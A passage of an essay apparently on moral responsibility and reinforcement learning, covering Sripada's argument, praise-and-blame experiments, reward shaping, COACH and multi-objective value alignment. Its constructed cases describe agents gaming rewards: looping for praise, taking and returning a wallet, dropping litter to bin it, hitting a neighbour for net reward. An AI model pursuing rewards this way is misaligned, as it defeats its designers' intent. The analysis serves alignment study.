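The agent also cannot learn to want something else, because learning needs a standard of success and the reward function is that standard. The agent adjusts its estimates and its policy to meet the standard, but it has no other standard by which to adjust the reward function itself. Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function is, intuitively, not responsible for its bad actions.

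Sripada qualifies this for humans, who are not born wanting particular things such as a win for the Detroit Lions, an American football team. A boy who enjoys his father's company and likes watching athletes may come to find the team's victories rewarding. Biology fixes only the basis on which such attachments form, and his experience determines which team he supports. Sripada says it is an open empirical question whether humans really are reinforcement learners, though he has argued elsewhere that they are.

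Older arguments against responsibility rely on determinism, or on the principle that you are responsible for acting on a desire only if you are responsible for having it. Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, based his "Basic Argument" on that principle. Sripada claims to need neither determinism nor the principle.

He considers several ways the agent might gain control over its aims. A larger world with more choices would not help, since the same reward function would govern all of them. Having the agent take the recommended action with probability x and another with probability 1 − x would make it harder to predict but give it no more control. A designer could also add a higher-order reward function that chooses among ordinary ones, but someone would have to fix that function in advance, so the same problem would arise at the higher level.

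A more promising idea is to reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and let it work out what that is. The agent might begin with the principle that it may deceive others for its own gain, apply Kant's test of whether it could will this as a universal law, and drop the principle when it fails. Sripada replies that an agent that starts with the instruction to do whatever its selfish interests require could reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning, but have no motive to act on it.

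The last defence draws on Bayesian learning. Two people who start with very different beliefs will nearly agree after seeing enough evidence, provided neither began certain, and perhaps different aims would converge in the same way. Sripada replies that the analogy matches the wrong parts. A Bayesian's beliefs correspond to the robot's estimates, which do converge. If two robots start by valuing the return of a wallet at 0.9 and −0.9, and both return every wallet, receive praise each time and learn with α = 0.5, their estimates differ by less than 0.002 after ten rounds. The reward function corresponds to the rule that scores beliefs for accuracy, and evidence does not change that rule. If a designer had counted praise as −1 for one of the robots, its estimate would approach −1 while the other's approached 1, and further experience would not bring them together.

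Sripada is right about the analogy, and his replies on scale and randomness are hard to fault. The assumptions he makes before those replies are weaker.

### Is the reward function the agent's own aim?

Sripada's claim about what the agent cannot do depends largely on his definitions. If "knowingly" means with accurate estimates of reward, and "competently" means choosing the action with the highest estimate, then the agent cannot knowingly and competently choose less reward. By the same reasoning, a perfect bargain hunter cannot knowingly pay the higher price. This reasoning applies to a perfect maximiser, but a trained robot's responsibility depends on what it actually does, and the robot may be nothing like a perfect maximiser.

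It is also unclear whether the aim belongs to the agent. In the wallet case, the reward function is the designer's rule that praise counts as 1 and blame as −1. Suppose she trains the robot to return wallets, switches off learning and then reverses the rule. The robot keeps returning wallets. Every return is an error under the new rule, but it is hard to see why it should be an error by the robot's own standards. Some researchers hold more generally that trained agents need not aim at reward. Sripada's claim is stronger if the robot continues to learn, because the new rule will gradually reverse its values, whatever it was aiming at before.

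A robot with a fixed reward function can still change in the way moral criticism is usually meant to produce. Suppose the pickpockets' pupil, which values keeping wallets at 0.875, moves to an honest town. With α = 0.5, three rebukes lower that value to −0.77. The robot has reversed its valuation of theft because people objected to theft, even though praise has counted as 1 throughout. It cannot learn to stop responding to praise, so its values still depend on how its neighbours respond.

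Human aims may be more flexible still. In *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, Morris and Cushman (2018) use reinforcement learning to restate the main theories of why people follow social norms, and ask which variables in the learner a norm might change. If a norm can change how rewarding a person finds an action, the human reward function is not fixed in the way the cheese-lover's is. Sripada could answer that biology still fixes how norms take hold, but that constraint is much looser than a taste for cheese, and would less obviously excuse anyone.

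Finally, being unable to act otherwise may not be an excuse. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Black, who is ready to interfere with Jones's thinking if Jones shows any sign of not doing what Black wants. Jones does it for his own reasons, and Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible. A robot that keeps a wallet because it values money might be in Jones's position. But people hesitate to blame victims of brainwashing, who also act on desires they really have, and a designer who writes a reward function looks rather like a brainwasher. To settle which comparison is right, Sripada would need to explain why aims that someone else installed excuse an agent. That explanation would probably rely on something like Galen Strawson's principle.

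His examples also concern bad actions. Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin have questioned whether praise and blame require the same abilities. If deserving either requires only the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, a robot whose reward function favours good actions could deserve praise for them, even though its badly designed twin deserved no blame.

### Grading and the young child

If Sripada is nonetheless right, owners can change the robot's conduct by grading it, but the robot never deserves blame. Smart would see nothing missing, because the robot responds to motives. So does the cheese-lover, which will knowingly pick grapes if someone rewards it with cheese. Sripada denies the robot a kind of desert that Schlick and Smart thought nobody needed. The dispute makes a practical difference only if moral learning requires more than grades.

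The example of young children suggests that a learner can at least begin without deserving blame. Jefferson says that when a one-year-old hits a playmate, she takes the child's hand away and says "no", but does not blame the child. Jane, an older girl who kicks little Jimmy, is told off and asked how she would feel if someone did that to her, and she may lose her half-hour of computer games. Jefferson regards Jane as partly responsible and blames her accordingly. Parents also pretend a little, acting more serious than they feel. Strawson thought that they can take neither the objective attitude nor the full human one towards a small child, and that "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances". Behdadi (2024), in *Blame as participant anger*, goes further and argues that young children may already be participants in the practice of blame.

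So even if Sripada's conclusion is true, it does not show that a machine cannot learn morality, because children evidently learn a good deal of it before anyone considers them fully blameworthy.

But they are not evidence that grades are enough, because hardly any child gets only grades. Jane hears an explanation along with her punishment, and her parents treat her as someone who will soon understand it. Blame without this support may also teach the wrong lesson. David Brink and Dana Nelkin (2022) cite studies suggesting that blame can make it harder for children to adopt a norm as their own, and can leave them with external motives instead of moral ones. A child who has learned only to avoid a scolding has the same reason as the robot to behave well when watched.

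Children also learn to hold the attitudes that adults direct at them. Jane will soon feel guilty about kicking Jimmy, and indignant when another child kicks him. Strawson thought that these capacities develop together, and that someone who made demands on others only on his own behalf would be a "moral solipsist". The wallet robot's estimates cover only its own actions, so even if a thousand rebukes stop it from stealing, it will have no view about another robot that steals.

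## What people convey when they praise and blame a learner

Jane's parents explain why she should not have kicked Jimmy. But she could learn something even from a sharp "Jane!", because she can work out what her parents mean. The wallet robot cannot do this, so its designer has to decide in advance what owners mean when they praise or blame it.

Suppose a robot is returning a lost wallet and turns into the owner's street. The owner sees it and calls out "Good!" She may be giving a *reward*, which the robot should collect as often as it can. She may mean that the robot did better than usual, because last week it walked past the street, in which case her praise is closer to an *advantage*. Or she may be sending a *message* that this is the correct way to go, in which case she would be puzzled if the robot kept walking up and down the street to hear "Good!" again.

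If the robot makes a single choice, all three readings can lead it to the same action. They can lead to different behavior when a task takes several steps, because a robot that collects rewards may earn more by repeating a step than by finishing the task.

### Paying a dog to walk in circles

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people use rewards and punishments to reinforce behavior or to communicate. The learner was a cartoon dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. It was supposed to walk from the bottom left corner up the left side, then along the top to a house in the top right corner, while staying out of the garden that covered the other four tiles.

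In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 dogs take one step each, which covered every possible move. After each step, the participants set a slider that ranged from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The experimenters recorded the answers as numbers from −1 to 1.

A person teaching a dog that collects rewards has to make sure that no other route earns it more than going home. But 36 of the 39 people gave feedback that let the dog gain reward by walking in circles. Some of these circles were a step forward and a step back along the path. The longest took the dog up the path, down through the garden and back to its starting tile in six steps, and earned it 1.20 on average, more than the largest single reward on the scale.

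The figure of 36 does not depend on treating the slider's numbers as exact. The experimenters also asked each person which sequences of feedback a dog would like, and they counted a circle through the garden only if that person's own answers made it a gain for the dog. Of the 39 people, 25 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises to no feedback.

The teachers used different methods. Fifteen praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as people would if they were using praise and punishment to send messages. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished any step into the garden. Ho and colleagues had not predicted the second pattern. They suggest these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the rest for later.

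Whether people used words or physical rewards and punishments also made no detectable difference. In a follow-up, 36 of the 40 people who could shock, tap, rub or feed the dog rewarded it for walking in circles. So did 35 of the 40 who could only scold or praise it, mildly or strongly.

A small calculation shows how sensible feedback leads to this. Put the dog two steps from the house. The teacher gives +0.5 for a step forward, −0.2 for a step back and +1 for entering the house, which ends the lesson. With a discount of γ = 0.9, walking straight in is worth

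0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.40

Stepping forward and back for ever is worth

0.5 − 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9² × 0.5 − … = (0.5 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.68

The dog therefore never goes in. Even when the door is one step away, entering earns 1 while turning back earns about 1.3 in the long run.

Each of the teacher's three numbers is a reasonable comment on the step it follows. They cause problems only because the learner adds them up, and a patient learner adds up more of them. With these rewards, a dog with a discount factor below about 0.87 goes into the house, because it gives too little weight to later praise.

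The teacher could also stop the circling by punishing a step back more heavily. Anything harsher than −0.26 is enough here because circling then yields less reward than the intended behaviour, although the dog could still gain a small net reward from each circle. Ho and colleagues prove that if circling yields more reward than the intended behaviour, and the teacher's feedback stays the same, a learner that maximises reward will not end up doing what the teacher intended.

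### Rewards that make circling useless

Engineers had run into this problem much earlier. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described training a learner to ride a bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can safely add to a task. The designer first gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. When the learner moves from s to a new situation s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

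F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential works like height on a hill. The learner gains reward for climbing but loses it on the way down, so it cannot accumulate reward by going up and down repeatedly. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper, goes through the proof. The extra rewards lower the value of every action available in s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best.

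In the dog's case, if the last tile before the house has a potential of 0.556 and every other place, including the house, has a potential of 0, a step forward onto that tile still earns 0.9 × 0.556 = 0.5. The penalty for stepping back, however, rises from 0.2 to 0.556, so a full circle is worth 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.556 = 0. Entering the house earns 1 − 0.556 = 0.444, so walking straight in is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.444 = 0.90, the same as if the teacher had rewarded only entering the house.

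This is an unnatural way to praise anyone. The teacher has to punish a step back more than she praises a step forward, and give less for reaching the goal than for the step before it. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition, except one that only rescales all the rewards, can make a worse policy score best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment.

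The wallet robot can exploit praise in the same way. If owners thank it for returning wallets and nobody notices when it takes one, it can collect praise repeatedly by taking the same wallet every evening and returning it every morning. A potential that is higher when the owner has the wallet would remove this gain, because taking the wallet would reduce the robot's reward by about as much as returning it increases it. But the designer can only apply that penalty when someone detects the theft.

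### A learner that infers what the teacher meant

The alternative is to leave the teacher's feedback as it is and change how the learner uses it. Ho and colleagues built a learner that treats feedback as evidence about which behaviour the teacher has in mind. It starts with a range of possible rules, each of which says what to do on every tile. It then revises the probability of each rule by Bayes' formula:

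P(rule | feedback) ∝ P(rule) × P(f₁ | rule) × P(f₂ | rule) × …

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the teacher's responses. The learner assumes that the teacher is likely to respond positively to a correct action and negatively to an incorrect one. In the version that people taught, the likelihood of feedback f is 1/(1 + e⁻²ᶠ) if the action was correct and 1/(1 + e²ᶠ) if it was not. A treat (f = 1) has a likelihood of 0.88 for a correct action and 0.12 for an incorrect one. For a mild rebuke (f = −0.2), the likelihoods are 0.40 and 0.60.

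The dog at the door might consider only two possibilities, that it should go in or that it should turn back, and give them even odds. If it turns back once and receives −0.2, and later goes in and receives +1, the weight for "go in" becomes 0.60 × 0.88 = 0.53 and the weight for "turn back" becomes 0.40 × 0.12 = 0.05. The dog is then about 92% sure that it should go in. Praise for stepping forward on the previous tile is evidence only about that tile, so no amount of it can make up for the rebuke for turning back, as it would for a dog that adds up rewards.

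To test whether this matters with real teachers, the researchers ran three experiments with 180 people each. Every participant trained one learner for ten "days", each ending when the learner reached its goal or had taken ten steps. In two experiments the learner looked like a dog. In the third it was Alex, a four-year-old with muddy feet who had to reach the bathroom without walking on the white carpet, and participants could only praise or scold him. In each experiment, a third of the participants unknowingly taught a learner that inferred the intended behaviour, and the rest taught one that maximised reward.

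People taught all the learners to stay on the path, but only those teaching the inferring kind could reliably teach it to finish. The reward maximisers tended to stay on the path and collect praise until the day ended.

A reward maximiser could learn the task, since simulated teachers that rewarded only the final step and punished wrong moves succeeded with every kind of learner. The human teachers did not reduce their praise for the early steps any more for learners that exploited it than for learners that did not. In one experiment, they gave more praise to the learners that could plan ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

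People reduce their praise when a learner keeps getting things right. In another experiment, a dog followed a script in which it improved and then performed perfectly for seven days. When it finally walked the six-step circle, the feedback totalled only 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. Teachers who have enough time may therefore stop rewarding circles, but a real reward maximiser would probably have started circling long before it completed seven perfect days.

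These results are strong evidence against the idea that people give praise as a reward, but weaker evidence about what people would do with a robot. The participants knew that the dogs and the child were virtual, but the researchers did not present any of them as a robot or an AI system. Ho and colleagues report, though, that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such circles by mistake. They also mention experiments that Victoria McGeer conducted with two psychologists, in which people who punished a wrongdoer felt satisfied only if he showed that he had understood the punishment as a message. That fits Strawson's view that blame expresses a demand, since someone who makes a demand wants the other person to understand it. A learner that only lowers an estimate in a table has not understood the demand.

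### Praise for doing better than usual

The inferring learner has a weakness too, because it assumes that the teacher judges each action by a fixed standard, so that the same step always deserves the same response. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption with another cartoon dog, which had to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing the green ones.

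Participants learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described in the first two rounds. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the experimenters compared the responses to its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50:

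| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response to the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it when it was not. A learner that interpreted these responses as judgments against a fixed standard would conclude from the first group's responses that the detour was correct and from the other two groups' responses that it was wrong.

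An advantage changes in this way because it compares an action with what the learner usually does. Suppose that keeping a found wallet is worth 0, leaving it at a police station is worth 0.5, and returning it to the owner is worth 1. If the robot has always kept wallets, leaving one at the police station has an advantage of +0.5, and the owner is pleased with the robot's progress. If it has always returned them to the owner, the same action has an advantage of −0.5, and she wonders what has gone wrong.

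Treating such praise as a fixed reward can make a good learner worse. The wallet robot valued returning wallets at 0.875 after three rounds of thanks. Suppose that owners then come to expect its honesty and stop thanking it. If silence counts as 0 and the step size is 0.5, three more returned wallets reduce the estimate to 0.44, then 0.22, then 0.11. If the robot values leaving wallets on the pavement at 0.15, it will now start leaving them there.

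MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure in a real robot with TAMER, an existing method that treats feedback as examples of a reward. They trained a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rewards in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They then gave it a single reward for staying, and it moved forward. One reward was less than the robot's estimate for staying, so the praise lowered that estimate below the one for moving forward.

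Their alternative is an algorithm called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It does not store what an action is worth. It adjusts the policy directly, by the rule

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The symbol θ stands for the numbers that control the policy, π(s, a) is the probability of action a in situation s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that would raise this probability fastest. Praise (a positive f) makes the robot more likely to repeat the action, and blame makes it less likely. Silence leaves θ unchanged, so a reliable robot stays reliable when people stop praising it. In this basic form, the rule responds only to feedback on the step just taken and does not add up future praise, so the dog would gain nothing from its circle either.

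COACH provably leads to a policy that no small change can improve, provided that the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average. The advantage depends on the learner's current policy, which the trainer has to estimate by watching what the learner does. The wheeled robot learned five behaviours with COACH in under two minutes each, including some that TAMER failed to learn. But the trainer had co-written the paper and knew what kind of feedback the algorithm needed, so the demonstration does not show how well COACH would work for a trainer without that knowledge, such as the wallet's owner.

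The dog experiment also fits the advantage reading only in part. A dog that has always taken the detour, and takes it again, is doing as well as usual, so its advantage should be zero. People gave it −18.3, which was not reliably different from their response to the good dog that had become worse. They may have expected the dog to improve by the third round and been annoyed that it had not. Ho and colleagues' results differ from the theory in the other direction, because their teachers still praised correct steps after seven perfect days, when the advantage of those steps would have been zero. So people do compare a learner with some standard, but its own past behaviour is only one possibility.

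### Praise for what nobody had to do

Moral praise involves a different comparison, between what someone did and what people in general do or have to do. *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required* (Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro, 2024) reports six studies of this comparison.

In the first, 150 Americans each named one action that they considered a duty and one that went beyond duty. They then rated on seven-point scales how much praise someone would deserve for doing it, and how much blame for not doing it. The last row adds the two together:

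| | Duty | Beyond duty |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for acting | 3.84 | 5.53 |
| Blame for not acting | 4.81 | 3.26 |
| Sum | 8.65 | 8.79 |

People thought that someone deserves more praise for going beyond duty (which philosophers call a *supererogatory* act) than for doing a duty, and more blame for neglecting a duty than for omitting a supererogatory act. For both kinds of act, blame ratings rose with how strongly people thought that one *should* do the act, while praise ratings had little to do with it. Asking what people blame others for omitting is therefore a better way to learn what is required than asking what they praise.

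The two kinds of action also differed in who benefited. The duties people listed that helped a particular person nearly always helped a close relative or someone similarly close, while the acts beyond duty mostly helped strangers. So the first study cannot separate the effect of duty from that of helping a stranger.

The remaining studies examined the reverse question of what people conclude from hearing praise. One hundred people first answered a question about praise in general, and most expected someone praised for an action to repeat it. This is the ordinary view that praise reinforces behaviour. The answers changed when the researchers described particular cases.

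In the third study, 1,146 people imagined visiting a foreign country and seeing someone help an elderly man with his bags. When a bystander praised the helper, participants estimated that 51% of people in that country would help. The estimate was 60% when the bystander only remarked on the help and 62% when he said nothing. Participants also thought helping was less required and less expected in a country where people praised it. When they imagined that they had carried the bags themselves, a neutral remark lowered the estimated percentage as much as praise did.

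The fourth study used a game in which one player receives $10 and gives $4 of it to another. When an observer praised the gift, the 440 participants guessed that players give $3.40 on average, compared with $3.83 when the observer made no judgement. But they did not reliably predict that the praised player would give less the next time. Blame had a clearer effect, raising the predicted next gift from $3.97 to $4.49.

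In the last two studies, participants imagined leaving a 15% tip abroad, for a taxi driver in the first and at a restaurant in the second, and overhearing what their friend's wife thought of it. Those who overheard praise estimated that only about a quarter of locals tipped that much, while those who overheard no judgement estimated half or more. Compared with the no-judgement group, those who overheard praise also said they would tip less next time, and in the taxi study they found it more acceptable to do so. These results are predictions about imagined trips, so they don't show how people actually tip. All four of the later studies support the idea that people infer a lower norm from praise, but their results are less consistent about what people would do next.

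Blame made tipping seem more required in the taxi study, but in the restaurant study it did not change the extent to which people expected others to tip. Compared with participants who overheard no judgement, blamed participants in both studies gave lower estimates of how many locals tip 15%, and their answers varied more. This may be because the wife called the tip "rude" without saying why, so some participants may have concluded that they had tipped too little, and others that people there do not tip at all. A −1 given to a robot has the same problem, because it does not indicate the direction of the error.

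### Duties and favours in one number

If a designer converts praise into positive rewards and blame into negative ones, the robot's incentive to act is the reward for acting minus the reward for not acting. The sums in the table give this incentive, which is 3.84 − (−4.81) = 8.65 for a duty and 8.79 for an act beyond duty. The robot has almost the same incentive in both cases, although people regard the two quite differently.

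This becomes a problem when the robot cannot do both. For example, it may have time either to make a delivery it owes a customer or to carry a stranger's bags, but not both. If it makes the delivery, it receives praise for doing a duty and blame for omitting a favour, which gives 3.84 − 3.26 = 0.58. If it carries the bags, it receives praise for doing a favour and blame for neglecting a duty, which gives 5.53 − 4.81 = 0.72. The second total is slightly higher, so the robot carries the bags and neglects the delivery.

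The calculation is only an illustration, because participants rated praise and blame on separate scales and one point of blame may count for more than one point of praise. If the designer counts blame double, the delivery scores higher. But the robot would still neglect its duty to do two such favours, because it represents only how much it gains by an act and cannot represent the act as required.

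Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro argue in *A Theory of Moral Praise* (2020) that praise and blame are different kinds of evidence, whereas giving them opposite signs also assumes that they are the same kind. Someone who blames the wrong person may do serious harm, lose a friend or provoke retaliation, so people pay attention to what the person being judged intended and caused. Praising the wrong person usually carries little risk, so people are less exact about the details of a good act and care more about whether the person had good motives. Of 22 published papers that compared the two kinds of judgement, 20 found asymmetries of the kind the theory predicts. In some of the experiments, for instance, people reduced their blame for a bad act done on impulse but did not reduce their praise for an impulsive good one.

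If they are right, a rebuke can be much stronger evidence than a compliment. One thank-you raised the robot's probability that it was all right to open wallets only from 1/2 to 2/3. If owners blame the robot for 40% of its unacceptable acts but only 2% of its acceptable ones, one rebuke lowers the probability that an act was acceptable from 1/2 to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.40), or about 5%. A designer who counts praise as 1 and blame as −1 ignores this difference.

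### Finding the baseline

If praise compares an act with a baseline, a learner cannot tell from the praise alone how good the act was. In that case, the response is f = v − b, where v is the value of the act and b is the baseline, and the learner observes only f. Praise of 0.5 for returning a wallet might mean that returning it is worth 0.9 where people expect 0.4, or 0.5 where they expect 0.

People seem to take the baseline into account when someone praises them. Ho and colleagues describe earlier research by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others on the "praise paradox". When learners think a teacher does not know how able they are, praise pleases them and criticism discourages them. When they think the teacher does know, the effect reverses, because praise then suggests that the teacher expected little of them and criticism suggests that she expected more.

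The wallet robot does not allow for what owners expect when it learns from their praise and blame. In an honest town, where owners take the return of a wallet for granted, they say nothing when the robot returns one and blame it when it keeps one. It learns a value of 0 for returning and −1 for keeping. In a careless town, where hardly anyone returns wallets, owners thank the robot when it returns one and say nothing when it keeps one, so it learns 1 for returning and 0 for keeping. The robot returns wallets in both towns, because returning is worth 1 more than keeping in each. But if its values are supposed to be moral evaluations, it has learned that returning a wallet is good in the careless town and neutral in the honest one.

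To interpret praise correctly, the robot would need to know what the speaker expected of it in particular, what people there usually do, and what they consider required. It can estimate the speaker's expectations by noticing how responses change as its own habits change, and it can estimate what people usually do by watching them. What they consider required is harder to find out, and for that the robot has to know how people respond when someone fails to act. An act is probably optional if owners praise it but do not mind its absence, and it is probably a duty if they are silent when it is done but angry when it is not.

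A well-behaved robot never finds this out from its own experience, because it always returns the wallet. The learner that Ho and colleagues built would not find out either, because it treats silence as no evidence. The robot could keep a wallet to see what happens, but that would do the owner some harm. It could also listen to what people say to others who keep one, but then it would have to learn from praise and blame directed at someone else.

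## Writing praise and blame into a reward function

A designer who already knows which acts are required and which are merely welcome can write that distinction into the reward before training starts. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) developed a way to do this in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They were wary of machines that learn morality by watching people, because such machines pick up human habits, which may be unethical, and have no explicit record of rules they must never break, such as a rule against stealing for a robot that does the shopping.

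In this approach, the designer decides in advance what deserves praise or blame. The agent receives the corresponding number whenever it acts, and nobody comments on what it does.

### Norms and degrees of praise

If every good act were a duty and every bad act forbidden, a list of rules would describe morality completely. Because some good acts go beyond duty, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define a moral value, such as civility, as a pair:

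v = ⟨N, E⟩

N is a finite set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges an action. E gives an action a number from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (highly praiseworthy). N and E have to agree, so E must be negative for a prohibited action and zero or higher for an obligatory one.

In their example game, two agents walk to work each day, and the one on the left finds rubbish blocking its way. It can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but may hit the agent on the right, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. The agent on the right follows a fixed routine, except that it has a 50% chance of standing still at the start. Civility contains one norm, which prohibits hitting the other agent. Hitting has an E of −1 and using the bin has an E of 1. The agent may throw the rubbish aside if doing so hurts nobody.

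The designer turns the pair into two rewards and adds them:

R_N = −1 for each norm that the agent breaks, and 0 if it breaks none

R_E = max(0, E)

R_v = R_N + R_E

An agent breaks a norm by doing something prohibited or by failing to do something obligatory. In the litter game, hitting the neighbour scores −1, using the bin scores 1, and throwing the rubbish harmlessly aside scores 0. The max replaces a negative E with 0, so the agent is punished only for breaking norms. An act that is blameworthy but permitted scores 0, the same as a neutral one. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose this to avoid restricting the agent further.

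They call a policy ethical if it breaks no norm and collects as much reward for praiseworthy acts as any policy can. They then prove that if at least one ethical policy exists, every policy with the highest total of R_v is ethical. The total from norms can never exceed 0, and the total from praise can never exceed some maximum, M, so their sum can never exceed M. If one policy reaches both 0 and M, any policy that falls short on either has a lower sum and cannot be the best.

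The agent also wants to get to work. Its own reward, R₀, is 20 at its destination and −1 everywhere else. The designer adds the moral reward to this with a weight, w:

R = R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

Only three policies can come out best, depending on the weight. The table gives the long-run total of each reward, with a discount of 0.7:

| Policy | Own goal | Norms | Praise | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
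| Throws the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 | below 5.2 |
| Only avoids hitting the neighbour | 1.43 | 0 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The first figure fits a journey of four steps, worth −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 20 × 0.343 = 4.67. Two more steps, for the trip to the bin, reduce it to 0.59. The praise for using the bin is worth only 0.24 because it comes late (0.7⁴ = 0.24). For the bin to win, the weight has to satisfy

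0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w

which gives w > 7. When Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set it to 7.1, an agent with a standard learning algorithm settled on using the bin within 1,500 rounds. They also prove that a large enough weight exists for every finite environment that meets their condition.

The 7 is the weight above which being uncivil no longer earns this agent more total reward on this street, not a measure of how much civility matters. If the reward were 40 for reaching the destination and −2 for every other step, the weight would have to exceed 14, although the neighbour would be no worse off when hit. *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, Rodríguez Soto's doctoral thesis (2023), describes the general aim as designing environments in which ethical behaviour is in the agent's best interest. Schlick, who thought that responsibility was a matter of finding where a motive would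 be effective, could have described the method in the same terms.

### Two constructed cases

The published game is simple enough for the formula to give sensible results. Two invented variations show where it does not.

In the first, the neighbour stands in a narrow passage, and two pieces of rubbish and the only bin are beyond him. The agent can get through by throwing something at him so that he steps aside. This breaks the norm and scores −1, but the agent can then bin both pieces and score +2. Its moral reward is −1 + 2 = 1, compared with 0 for leaving the neighbour alone, so it hits him. A larger weight on morality, w, strengthens this incentive because it multiplies the whole sum.

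With the discount of 0.7, the choice also depends on distance. If the agent can bin the two pieces on its next two steps, hitting the neighbour is worth −1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 0.19. If it bins each piece one step later, hitting the neighbour is worth −1 + 0.49 + 0.343 = −0.17, so the agent doesn't do it.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the case does not meet the theorem's condition. No policy both respects the norm and collects the maximum praise of 2. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare their condition to the principle that "ought implies can", but the condition is stricter. The agent in the passage can obey every norm, but not while earning as much praise as an agent that breaks one.

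A separate, heavier penalty for breaking norms would solve the problem. If the agent can earn at most 1 per step for praiseworthy acts and its discount is 0.7, all the praise it could earn after hitting the neighbour is worth at most 0.7/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 2.33, so a penalty of 2.4 would be enough. With a discount of 0.99, the penalty would have to exceed 99.

In the second case, the agent carries a sandwich wrapper. The game rewards it for binning rubbish it finds in its way, so it earns nothing by putting the wrapper straight into the bin. Dropping the wrapper scores 0, even if the designer has given littering an E of −0.5, because no norm forbids littering where nobody gets hurt. So the agent drops the wrapper, finds it in its way, bins it and earns 1. If it can also take the wrapper back out of the bin, it has a reward cycle like those that kept the cartoon dogs from going home.

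The theorem applies here because its condition holds. The agent breaks no norm and collects as much praise as any policy can, so its policy is ethical by definition, while the policy of an agent that puts its wrapper directly in the bin is not. The proof guarantees that the agent will learn what the designer specified, even when, as here, the specification is wrong.

Including negative evaluations in the reward would help only if they were large enough. With littering at −0.5, dropping the wrapper and binning it on the next step still earns −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2. A norm against littering would subtract 1 from the agent's reward and remove the gain, but the designer would have to think of adding it. A person who had seen the whole episode would not praise the agent for cleaning up its own mess. R_E depends only on the present situation and action, so it gives the same value for binning a wrapper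 whoever dropped it.

### Putting values in order

Another remedy for the case of the passage is to rank moral considerations, so that no gain in a lower one can make up for a loss in a higher one. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) rank whole moral values in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, giving each value its own reward. In their main example, a self-driving car has to respect safety, comfort and "achievement" (their name for the agent's own goal), and it learns to drive differently depending on how the designer ranks the three.

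*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, an earlier workshop paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), sets out a version of the method in detail. The designer compares two policies on the highest-ranked value and looks at the next one only if they tie, as in alphabetical order. Achievement may have any rank except the first, because the end does not justify the means.

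A standard learner still needs one number, so the method converts the ranking into weights. The 2023 paper proves that suitable weights exist in any finite environment. Such an environment has a smallest possible loss on the top value and a largest possible gain on all the others, so a large enough weight on the top value makes even the smallest loss outweigh that gain.

The car receives 14 at its destination and −1 at other times, and it loses 10 whenever it hits a pedestrian or drives over bumpy ground. The designer ranks safety first, comfort second and achievement last. A car trained only for achievement would score 10 on that value but incur penalties of 20 and 7.5 on the other two. The ethical policy scores 6 for achievement and incurs no penalties, and the car learns it easily once it has the right weights.

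Those weights are 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, following the order in which the paper lists its rewards, though one sentence in the paper suggests that the last two should be swapped. In the listed order, safety has the lowest weight even though it is the highest value. The method allows this because it only has to make the ethical policy score best on one street, where a careful car can avoid both pedestrians and bumps.

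The same weights could be disastrous on a different street. Suppose roadworks force the car to either drive over a bump or hit a pedestrian. The penalty is 7.5 for the bump and 5.5 for the pedestrian, so the car hits the pedestrian. The designer could have prevented this by raising the weight on safety to 100. This would not have reduced the ethical car's reward on the original street, where it never incurs the safety penalty. But the method is designed to find small weights because it assumes that incentives are expensive to provide.

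Calculating the weights also takes a long time when there are many values. On a test problem, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues needed less than 12 minutes for six values and nearly five hours for seven, though the version with seven values also had seven times as many situations. Almost all of that time goes into finding the policies that could be best under some set of weights.

### What one number cannot express

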